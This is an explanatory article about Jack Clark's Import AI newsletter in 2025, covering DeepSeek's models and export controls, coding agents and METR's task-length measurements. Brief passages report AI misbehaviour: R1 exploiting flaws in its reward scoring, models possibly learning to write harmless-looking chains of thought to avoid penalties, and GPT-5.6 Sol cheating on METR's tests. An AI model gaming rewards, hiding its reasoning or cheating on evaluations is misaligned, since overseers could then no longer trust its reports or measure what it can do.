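# Import AI in 2025: DeepSeek, coding agents and forecasts of powerful AI

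## What Import AI is and how an issue is built

Import AI is an email newsletter about artificial intelligence research. Jack Clark has written it since August 2016. He is a former technology journalist and a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On the newsletter's page, he says its purpose is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people. In a typical issue, Clark summarises a handful of new research papers, comments on why each one matters, and closes with a very short science fiction story. In 2025 he wrote repeatedly about the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek and what they meant for attempts to control AI, about AI systems that write software and do AI research, and about how soon very powerful AI would arrive.

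### The author and his interests

Clark comes from Brighton in England and has a humanities degree. He describes himself as having been the world's only distributed systems reporter at The Register, a technology news site, and then the world's only neural network reporter at Bloomberg. Alistair Barr, his editor at Bloomberg, recalls in *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016* (2025) that Clark asked him to go for a walk and announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, then a non-profit less than a year old. Barr told him it was a terrible idea. Barr also remembers that when colleagues asked how to find better AI stories, Clark would tell them to "just read the research papers", which is more or less what he does publicly in Import AI.

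Clark's first issue, sent on 1 August 2016, looks little like the later ones. It is a page of short notes, some only a sentence or two long, with many jokes and no essay or story. Three weeks later, in issue 4, Clark told readers that he had joined OpenAI as "Strategy and Communications Director" and would keep writing in his spare time. He wrote the first three issues as a working journalist and has written nearly all the rest while employed at an AI lab.

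He rose to policy director at OpenAI, left in 2020, and co-founded Anthropic with six others a few months later. He was its head of policy throughout 2025. In March 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026), the company made him head of public benefit and put him in charge of a unit that studies the risks of AI. A separate public policy team, under Sarah Heck, works on subjects where Anthropic has settled positions, including export controls.

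By 27 January 2025 Clark had produced 397 issues in about 443 weeks, or roughly nine issues every ten weeks. An undated biography on the Import AI website puts the readership at 70,000 people a week, and a later one, the ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, puts it at more than 100,000. Both numbers probably come from Clark himself. It is harder to establish who the readers are, but Barr writes that many AI researchers follow the newsletter, and *Import AI 396* offers some evidence of this. Clark had covered a paper about Intel's AI chips, and its authors emailed him to clarify which generation of chip they had tested. He added a postscript thanking them.

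Clark has a financial stake in much of what he covers. He reports on Anthropic's rivals, Anthropic's own models, and government policies that Anthropic lobbies for. In January 2025, Barr relayed press reports that Anthropic was raising funds at a $60 billion valuation and that its founders were about to become billionaires.

Export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, are the clearest policy example. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to tighten them, as Jones reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (2025). In April, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) urged the Commerce Department to maintain and strengthen them. The company's stated reasons are national security and economic prosperity, but keeping the best chips from Chinese labs also handicaps its competitors.

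Anthropic's lobbying spending grew quickly during the same months, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $910,000 in the second, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). It spent $3.1 million over the whole year, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports more than $3.5 million for the first half of 2026 alone. These sums are not huge for the industry (Meta spent $5.99 million in a single quarter of 2026). The topics matter more than the amounts. In its federal disclosure for early 2026, Anthropic listed "Export Controls and Distillation" among the matters it had raised with Congress and the White House. Distillation, training one model on another model's outputs, is central to what Clark wrote about DeepSeek in January 2025.

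Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, tends to ignore bold predictions from AI labs because the labs are also raising money and trying to influence policy. When Clark made some in an interview with *Politico*, Willison made a partial exception for him because of the newsletter. That seems about right for the newsletter's summaries, since each links to the paper and readers can check the summary against it. The exception is less reassuring about the conclusions Clark draws from the papers, which readers usually have no way to check. In *Import AI 477* (2026), Clark called himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and an agent behind it, and wrote that he was trying to be clear about his "own culpability". But he does not always disclose his role where it is relevant. The issue of 27 January 2025 opens with an essay partly about how well Claude works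 for him, and he never mentions in the issue that his company makes Claude.

### The issue of 27 January 2025

That issue, *Import AI 397*, is a good example because it has every component the newsletter uses. It opens with an essay labelled "Import A-Idea", which Clark reserves for what he calls, in *Import AI 410*, an "occasional longer form essay series"; issue 396 has no such essay. The essay in 397 is about the social gap that may open between people who are curious enough to make full use of AI systems and people who are not.

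Five research items follow. The first covers a set of computer vision contests for boats, with tasks such as estimating the distance to a navigational marker using a model small enough to run on board. Clark noticed that Chinese teams had won three of the five contests. The second is a Microsoft Research proposal to build data centres from many small chips joined by optical links, instead of the fewer, larger chips used today. In the third, researchers at Tufts and other universities gave an ordinary language model pairs of promising protein sequences and told it to mutate or recombine them. This produced better candidates than a standard evolutionary algorithm did. The fourth is on DeepSeek's new model, R1. The fifth describes flying drones that inspect an underground mine, and Clark was delighted that the paper contains no machine learning.

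Clark put DeepSeek first in the issue's title, but only one of its five items was about DeepSeek. The previous issue had nothing on DeepSeek. It covered Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion on data centres, similarities between brains and neural networks, and a hobbyist who built a small nuclear fusion device in a kitchen with Claude's help. Reading only the 2025 items on DeepSeek, agents and forecasts makes Clark's interests seem narrower than they are.

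The items share a pattern. The headline is followed by a subtitle, often a joke, between two sets of dots. The next paragraph covers who did the work and what they found. Short labelled passages ("What they did", "It works well") follow, with long quotations from the paper. A paragraph beginning "Why this matters" comes near the end, followed by the link.

Clark stops reporting and gives his own view under "Why this matters". In the protein item, the researchers claimed that language models can propose useful protein variants and might speed up laboratory work. Clark draws the much broader conclusion that if all AI progress stopped today, people would still keep discovering new scientific uses for existing models. He may well be right, but the paper is one example in favour of that idea, and the researchers did not set out to test it. In the R1 item, Clark takes the account of how DeepSeek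 trained the model from DeepSeek's paper, but the conclusion that controlling AI had just become much harder is his own.

All five items have such a paragraph, as do five of the six items in issue 396 and four of the five in *Import AI 395*. The paragraphs vary a lot in substance, and the one on boats is mostly a quotation from the contest organisers plus a question about how long it will be before pirates have this technology. Clark also gives opinions elsewhere. Halfway through the item on Intel's chips, he objects that the researchers compared a 2019 chip with a 2017 Nvidia chip when a newer Nvidia model was available, and he suspects that the advantage would vanish in a fairer test. His headlines contain opinions too, and they are the least reliable part. The one on R1 has "800lk tokens" where the text below it has 800,000 samples. A token is a word or a piece of a word, while a sample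 here is a whole question with its worked answer, which can run to thousands of tokens.

The story comes last, under the heading "Tech Tales". In this issue, a man wakes on the last day on which any human can still beat the machines at anything, rides past cheering crowds to a convention centre, and sits down to play against a silver android. The story ends before the result. Clark adds that it was inspired by the thought that there may one day be a final test that AI systems have not passed, and by Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to a Google DeepMind program in 2016. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in March 2025, he said that these stories are often his way of grappling with whether AI systems are, or will become, conscious. The story in issue 395, for example, is narrated by a sentient AI that tries to get humans to notice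 it, as a ghost might. Fiction lets Clark explore this idea without having to defend it as analysis, which would be difficult.

### The vocabulary and the position in January 2025

Clark writes for people who already know the field's terms, and he rarely stops to define them.

A language model is a program that can write because it has learned from a huge amount of text to predict the next token. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little. The small model in the protein item has 8 billion of them. In reinforcement learning, a further kind of training, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule rewards successful attempts, and the training process changes the weights to make similar attempts more likely. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, or in programming, where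 the computer can run the code.

Developers use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read these steps, which could help people supervise the models. In the March interview, Clark said that if a company penalises a model for what appears in its chain of thought, the model may learn to produce chains that look harmless, and this could also damage its reasoning.

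Long chains cost money because they use more test-time compute, which is the computation a model does while answering rather than during training. Before reasoning models, most of the improvement came from bigger training runs. Now a developer could also get a better answer by letting the model work for longer, or by asking it the same question many times and taking the most common reply. Clark reported in issue 395 that the best-scoring version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had just announced, used 170 times as much compute as the low-scoring version. He noted that this makes the cost of running a model harder to predict.

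Distillation lets a developer skip much of this work. A strong model answers many questions, and the developer trains a weaker model on the answers, including the chains of thought. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and its maker cannot take it back or see what people do with it. With a closed model, customers send their questions to the company, which decides what they see.

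An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task with many steps. It might write code, run it, read the error message and try again. Issue 396 has an early example from FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science. FutureHouse wrote software for training agents on laboratory problems such as designing pieces of DNA, and a small open-weight model trained this way matched a much larger Claude model on some of the tasks.

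The leading publicly available reasoning model in January 2025 was OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had released a preview in September 2024 and the full version in December. It did not release the weights or show users the raw chains of thought, so competitors could not easily distil them. Later in December, OpenAI announced o3, which Clark took as proof that people who thought AI progress was slowing were wrong, but it had not made o3 generally available by January.

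The United States had by then been restricting China's supply of AI chips for more than two years. In October 2022 the Commerce Department introduced the main controls, which covered the most powerful chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, responded with versions for the Chinese market that stayed just inside the limits, chiefly by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. Chinese companies could buy these versions for about a year before the department tightened the rules to cover them in October 2023. In January 2025 it published a broader rule on exports of chips and model weights worldwide.

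All this was based on the idea that a country without the best chips would struggle to build the best models. DeepSeek then published R1, whose weights anyone could download. Clark judged that it broadly matched o1 on reasoning tasks.

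## DeepSeek's models and the case for chip export controls

DeepSeek made R1 by further training its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. It had released V3 in late December 2024, while Import AI was between issues, and Clark did not cover it in the 20 January issue. He mentioned V3 a week later as the base model for R1, and in several later issues only to compare other models with it. This left a gap in his coverage, because much of the early argument over export controls was about V3's cost.

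### The price of V3

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, splits much of the model into many small networks and routes each token to a few of them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, the version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for China. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

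The sum is a reasonable estimate of what one successful training run would cost someone who already knew exactly what to do. DeepSeek says in the same report that the sum excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Because it is based on an assumed rent for the chips, it also doesn't show what DeepSeek spent on buying chips or paying staff.

Some of the saving came from careful engineering. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time, and it arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. Engineers have an obvious reason to do this when their chips exchange data slowly, but it can also save money on faster chips.

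### How DeepSeek trained R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) began with an experiment called R1-Zero. They gave the V3 base model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. They rewarded it for a correct final answer and for following a set layout, and showed it no worked examples.

The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training method compared each answer with the rest of its group:

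$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $A_i$ is its score relative to the group. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, no answer scores above the others and the model learns nothing, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard for it. An older method estimates the expected reward with a second network, usually about as big as the model itself, so DeepSeek saved computing resources by not using one.

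R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to write "wait" and recheck its work. They were also hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, the researchers trained R1 in four steps:

1. They selected correct, readable chains of thought from R1-Zero, rewrote them in a conversational style with help from human annotators and V3, and fine-tuned the V3 base model on a few thousand of them.
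2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. They had the resulting model answer many questions several times and kept only the correct answers, which gave about 600,000 samples. They added about 200,000 on writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the V3 base model on the whole set.
4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning that included general requests. Other models scored those answers for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more training R1 tended to exploit flaws in the scoring.

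R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. It matched o1 on one test of real software repairs but scored lower on another coding test and on graduate-level science questions.

R1's training cost became public in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that R1 cost $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the base model, V3. DeepSeek again assumed $2 per chip-hour and counted only the main training runs. By these figures, adding reasoning cost about a twentieth as much as building V3.

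In the *Nature* documents, DeepSeek also responds to the suspicion that it had distilled OpenAI's models, saying that R1's success did not depend on rivals' output. Guo and colleagues concede that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but say they did not add them deliberately. A smaller experiment is better evidence. The researchers applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any o1 model was public. It reached 22.3% on the AIME, while Alibaba's own tuned version got 7.9%. The method can therefore produce reasoning without o1's chains of thought, though this doesn't prove that DeepSeek never used any.

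### The 800,000 samples

DeepSeek also fine-tuned other companies' open-weight models on its 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning at all. For comparison, it put one of them, Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters, through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. The scores are percentages:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Graduate science questions | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|---|
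| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Clark called this the most underhyped part of the release. His argument runs as follows:

1. About 800,000 worked samples turn a strong base model into a reasoning model.
2. Any reasoning model that shows its chains of thought can supply such samples.
3. R1 shows its chains of thought, and anyone can download it.
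4. So controlling chips and electricity cannot stop reasoning ability from spreading.

Clark thought that before R1, a government could have hoped to control both the chips and the platforms that serve reasoning models, because OpenAI kept o1's chains of thought hidden. With R1 freely available, he wrote, "all these forms of control have become moot".

The argument is mostly sound for abilities at R1's level. The dataset is tiny by the field's standards. Its samples average about 5,400 tokens, for a total of some 4.3 billion, or about one for every 3,400 tokens in V3's main training. But the method needs a "strong" model to start from. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on the AIME by 28.9% to 9.3% but lost to it on graduate science questions by 33.8% to 49.9%. Worked answers teach a model how to approach a problem, but do much less to supply knowledge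 it lacks. That knowledge comes from the expensive first stage of training, which Meta and Alibaba had paid for before they gave their models away. The spread Clark described depends on some company with a lot of chips continuing to pay for that stage and give away the resulting models.

Within two weeks, Clark reported in *Import AI 399* that the startup Prime Intellect had used R1 to produce SYNTHETIC-1, a free set of 1.4 million reasoning examples. More than half are mathematics problems, and the rest cover programming and science. This confirmed his prediction that outsiders could use R1 to generate training data, but no one had yet shown how good a model trained on that data would be.

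The same issue covers s1, a model from Stanford and other institutions. Its results suggest that a useful gain requires far fewer than 800,000 samples. The researchers collected about 59,000 questions and obtained a chain of thought for each from a Google model. They threw out every question that either of two Qwen models could answer, which left about 24,000. From these they picked 1,000 across many subjects, favouring those with long chains of thought. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them took about seven hours on an H100. The fine-tuned model was much better than the original Qwen at mathematics and science, but well short of R1 and o1. Choosing 1,000 samples at random, or for length or variety alone, worked less well.

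The s1 researchers got their chains of thought by sending questions to a closed Google model and did not need R1. A government that had kept R1 off the internet would not have prevented this, so Clark's warning about platforms was at least as important as his point about open weights.

A week later, in *Import AI 400*, Clark took an Apple study of distillation as a sign that "the science of proliferation" was coming together. Apple trained student models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. It found that distillation works better when the student has a modest amount of training data, but that ordinary training always wins with enough data and compute. A teacher can also be too capable for its student, because a weak student fails to imitate it and ends up worse. These results give Clark's view some support because they help people plan distillation, but they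 also show its limits. Apple studied the long first stage of training, so the results apply only loosely to a quick fine-tuning on R1's answers.

### Training spread over many places

Distributed training gave Clark a separate reason to doubt that governments could control AI through compute. Much AI policy assumes that a powerful model needs one huge data centre, which inspectors can find. Ordinary training needs fast links between chips because they exchange updates after every step. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing its updates.

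In *Import AI 398*, Clark described Streaming DiLoCo, an improved version of DiLoCo. The sites share one part of the model at a time, keep training meanwhile, and compress the shared numbers to 4 bits each. This cut the required bandwidth by about a factor of 100 with little loss of quality. DeepMind simulated models of up to 100 billion parameters, but the largest it trained had 4 billion. Clark imagined a thousand models, each being trained on a thousand or more scattered computers, "below the waterline" of official monitoring.

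In April, Clark reported in *Import AI 409* that Prime Intellect had begun training INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with 18 contributors in America, Australia and northern Europe. He had predicted a distributed run of 30 billion parameters by that month, and now predicted one of 70 to 100 billion by December. He counted the first prediction as confirmed, which is a little generous because Prime Intellect described INTELLECT-2 as a reinforcement learning run. The company's earlier 10-billion-parameter model remains the better comparison for building a model from scratch.

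By the summer Clark was more careful. In *Import AI 418* he covered DiLoCoX, a Chinese system whose developers partly trained a 107-billion-parameter model over deliberately slowed connections. They used 160 chips and did not disclose how much data they trained it on. Clark noted that this fell short of training a full model, and he suspected that centralised training would always be better because it wastes less time on communication.

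Distributed training is a much bigger problem for monitoring than for export controls. It lets people hide a training run or pool chips they already own in different places, but it doesn't give a country that is short of chips any more of them.

### Why compute still mattered

On 3 February, a week after writing that proliferation was guaranteed, Clark wrote that the response to DeepSeek was "a bit overhyped" and that "compute still matters". He expected Western labs to pull ahead with the large amounts of compute that export controls denied to China. He also expected a period of closer competition, because reasoning models were new and several Chinese teams had learned to make them. He cited Moonshot as an example, a Chinese startup whose Kimi k1.5 was only slightly weaker than R1.

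These positions can both be true. The 800,000 samples help spread an ability that some model already has, but creating a new ability still takes a better base model and more reinforcement learning, both of which require chips. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek likewise concluded that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going further may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. In their early tests, reinforcement learning did little for models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and worked properly only on bigger ones.

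Clark's argument rules out one purpose of chip controls but not another. The controls cannot keep a known ability away from everyone, but they might keep China from being first to develop the next one. His headline, "DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed", does not reflect this distinction. The value of a lead depends on how long it lasts and what the leader does with it, and Clark said little about either in these issues.

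Critics thought that the controls were failing. John Villasenor argued in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings Institution, 2025) that scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers towards more efficient methods and so made them stronger competitors. V3 fits this account, but it is hard to know how much of its efficiency was due to the controls, because no one can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips.

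Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Clark's colleague, replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He argued that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls steeply every year, and that V3 was roughly on that trend, performing close to American models seven to ten months older. He wrote that labs that learn to train more cheaply spend the savings on a better model, so labs with more chips still gain more from the same improvement in efficiency. This is a strong reply to the idea that efficiency makes chips unimportant, though Amodei had a commercial interest in the answer. It is a weaker reply to Villasenor, since efficient methods found under pressure still narrow the gap.

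In *The Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, argued that DeepSeek's V3 was a poor test of the export controls as tightened in October 2023. DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that were legal to buy before then, and data centres keep their chips for years. Heim added that a country also needs chips to serve models to users and to run experiments. On this view, the effects of the controls would appear later, and would limit how widely Chinese companies could deploy AI as much as how good their best model could be.

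### Huawei and Kimi

China could also get around the controls by making its own chips, and Clark followed Huawei's attempts closely. In April 2025 he reported that Huawei had trained Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. He judged the model good but not world-leading. It beat V3's base model on some tests and lost or tied on several widely used ones.

In June, Clark (2025) described CloudMatrix, a Huawei computer that joins 384 Ascend chips, in *Import AI 417*. Huawei ran R1 on it and got more output per unit of computing power than published figures show for Nvidia's chips. Clark called this "a fully decoupled stack", meaning the model, the software and the computer were all Chinese, although he added that Huawei most likely had the chips made abroad. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that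 the machine costs more and uses more power for the same work, and that China could not yet produce it domestically. Huawei had shown that it could design a rival to Nvidia's systems, but manufacturing, which the US controls on chip-making equipment target, was still the weak point.

In the same issue, Clark was surprised that the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, released in June, was still slightly behind R1 in mathematics. Mistral had raised more than $1 billion and could buy any Nvidia chip it liked. Skill, as well as access to chips, evidently mattered a lot while reasoning models were new.

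In July Moonshot released Kimi K2. In *Import AI 421*, Clark (2025) considered it the best open-weight model available. On a test of repairing real software it scored 65.8%, against 72.5% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and 54.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Clark placed it "a few months behind the US frontier", as DeepSeek had been, and told readers there was no cause for alarm. He also quoted Moonshot's apology for slow service, which the company blamed on heavy traffic and the model's size and promised to address by buying more machines. The slow service fits Heim's point about deployment, though any company with a suddenly popular product might have the same trouble.

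### The position in 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate K3's abilities.

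This estimate therefore does not show the widening lead that Clark expected in February 2025. It isn't conclusive, because it predates Moonshot's release of K3's weights and cannot include models that American labs haven't released. AI also advances more in a few months now than it did in early 2025.

Distillation may explain part of the narrow gap. In February 2025 Clark wrote that DeepSeek was "widely thought" to have trained partly on chains of thought from o1. Whether or not that is true, he was too quick to call control of platforms moot. Distilling R1 could only pass on R1's own abilities, so the owner of each stronger closed model still has a reason to control access to it.

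Protecting it may be politically difficult. Caixin Global's *Moonshot open sources Kimi K3 as US China AI tensions intensify* (2026) reports that Moonshot released K3's weights during a dispute over alleged intellectual property theft and possible sanctions. Nvidia's chief executive led an open letter arguing for targeted rules instead of sweeping restrictions. Its backers grew from 25 organisations on 24 July to 132 a few days later, including Google and OpenAI. A separate coalition of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies also opposed sanctions.

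## Coding agents and AI that does AI research

Clark also reported how much work people could hand over to reasoning models. His examples in January 2025 were small, such as a model making a program run faster by rewriting it a few times. By October, he said AI systems had begun to improve parts of their successors.

### From answering to working

In issue 396, Clark described an experiment by the blogger Max Woolf, who gave Claude 3.5 a job-interview-style coding puzzle. Given a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000, the program had to find the difference between the smallest and the largest whose digits add up to 30. Woolf then typed "write better code" four times. The new versions ran 2.7, 5.1, 4.1 and 99.7 times as fast as the first. When he started with detailed instructions instead, the first program was 58.7 times as fast as the original program from the first test. The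 next was only 9.1 times as fast, and the last two were 99.7 and 95.4 times as fast.

Clark concluded that a person may help by setting a model up well, but that the model, given enough rounds, can probably do the rest of the optimising better than the person. One puzzle and one model are thin evidence for this, and no person competed with Claude. Clark said he wanted more experiments.

FutureHouse's science agents, in the same issue, are better evidence that this kind of work was getting cheap. With a majority vote over many attempts, the small model matched Claude's best result on questions about DNA sequences for a hundredth of Claude's price of about a dollar a task. On questions about the scientific literature, it did worse than Claude's best result but beat a single attempt by Claude for a third of the cost.

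In March Clark covered debug-gym, software from Microsoft and two Canadian institutions that lets a model use a debugger, a program for pausing code and inspecting it as it runs. With the debugger, strong models solved more of one set of real software problems, although the best still solved only about half. The debugger made little difference on a set of simpler coding exercises.

In an essay of 27 January, Clark described his own experience as a user. He wrote that he prompted Claude bluntly and in shorthand, as he would an "incredibly high-context, patient, impossible-to-offend colleague", and that it responded almost perfectly. A few years earlier he would have needed elaborate prompts and extra software. He argued that if a plain request is now enough, technical skill matters less and curiosity matters more. Since people differ greatly in curiosity, and society does little to encourage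 it, he feared "inequality on steroids", in which a small caste would get a vast amount done while everyone else wondered why they could not.

Two months later he covered a field experiment at Procter & Gamble that supports the part about colleagues. Professionals there developed product ideas alone or in teams, with or without AI. Compared with individuals without AI, teams without AI did 0.24 standard deviations better and individuals with AI did 0.37 better. The experiment offers little evidence on whether curiosity will create inequality, because the researchers decided who got the AI. Clark gave little thought to money, although the cost of running o3 at its best suggested that rich users might pull ahead whether or not they were curious.

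### How long a task can be

On 24 March, in *Import AI 405*, Clark reported that METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, had tried to measure the change. METR looked for the length of task at which a model fails half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person takes. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and ran each model about eight times on every task. They then fitted a curve for each model:

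$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, and $\beta$ sets how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon.

The best model in Clark's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of one hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Those figures give $\beta = 1$ (with natural logarithms), so the formula simplifies to $p = 60/(60+t)$, with $t$ in minutes. The model would therefore finish about one in five four-hour tasks and one in nine eight-hour tasks.

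Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A working month is 167 hours, so getting there from one hour takes

$$\log_2 167 \approx 7.4 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 7.4 \times 7 \approx 52 \text{ months},$$

which leads from March 2025 to mid-2029. Kwa and colleagues put the date between mid-2028 and mid-2031, and Clark told readers that METR saw a high chance of it by 2030. At 80% success the sum starts from 15 minutes and ends in the autumn of 2030.

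Clark overstated the study's result when he took it to show how long "you can trust them to do something reasonably well by themselves", since few people would trust a worker who fails half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that a horizon describes how hard a task is, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though they were improving on those at a similar rate.

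METR has since updated its task set for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The horizons below are in minutes, and the last column shows what they would have been if they had doubled every seven months from one hour.

| Model | Released | Old task set | New task set | Seven-month trend |
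|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | about 70 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | about 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | about 145 |

The new tasks make progress look faster. They raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, lowered those of two early versions of GPT-4, and cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. But Opus 4.5 reached about twice the predicted horizon even on the old set. Its horizon of 320 minutes is five doublings short of a working month, which models would reach in September 2027 if each doubling took 131 days, or in February 2027 if each took 89 days, METR's figure for models since 2024.

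These dates depend on measurements that have become less reliable as models improve. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by a METR researcher, discusses a modelling mistake whose correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, according to bayesiansapien's *Import AI 455* (2026), a summary of one of Clark's later issues. In May 2026 METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

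Cheating then made the problem worse. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got 11.3 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 if it excluded them, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for models than 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Models therefore passed through part of the historical range with little improvement, which makes the long-run doubling rate a poor guide. The calculation from one hour upwards starts above that part of the range, so it is more reasonable there to assume that each doubling is equally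 hard.

### Slower developers and missed gorillas

Kwa and colleagues also gave people problems from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the software, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. A task that takes a newcomer an hour might therefore take someone who knows the code 3 to 12 minutes.

METR tested people of that second kind in a trial it published in July 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* (2025) discusses the abstract, which describes 16 developers who did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR allowed AI tools, mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on a random selection of the tasks. Developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had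 saved 20%.

That mistaken belief casts doubt on the evidence in Clark's January essay, which is his own sense of how much Claude helps him. He may still be right, because he was using Claude for many things he didn't already know how to do. *Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025) also quotes METR calling the result a "snapshot" of early-2025 tools in one setting.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and published an update in February 2026, listed in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, so METR couldn't get a clean comparison. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to 2026, but it is still good evidence that a model can do well on METR's tasks without saving an expert any time.

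Clark also reported failures. On 10 February he recommended a blog post by Chiraag Gohel, who had given ChatGPT and Claude a dataset whose points form a picture of a gorilla when plotted. Neither did a good job of spotting it. Clark called such lapses "cringe-inducingly dumb". They are a serious problem for research, which often depends on noticing something odd in the data.

In *Import AI 413*, Clark covered OSUniverse, a test of whether agents can operate ordinary desktop software. OpenAI's agent scored 47.8% on tasks that, according to the test's designers, an average office worker does perfectly. Clark's headline contrasts people's 100% with the best AI's 50%, but the designers had set the difficulty so that no current agent would score above 50%.

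### AI that writes chip code

Most of Clark's early examples of AI improving AI concern kernels. A kernel is a small low-level program that runs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Training repeats a few such operations an enormous number of times, so a faster kernel makes training cheaper.

On 17 February, under the headline "AI bootstrapping is definitely here", Clark reported that Nvidia engineers had put R1 in a loop. R1 wrote a kernel, a verifier program checked it and produced a new prompt, and R1 tried again. After 15 minutes the engineers had an improved kernel for attention, the operation a model uses to relate each token to the others.

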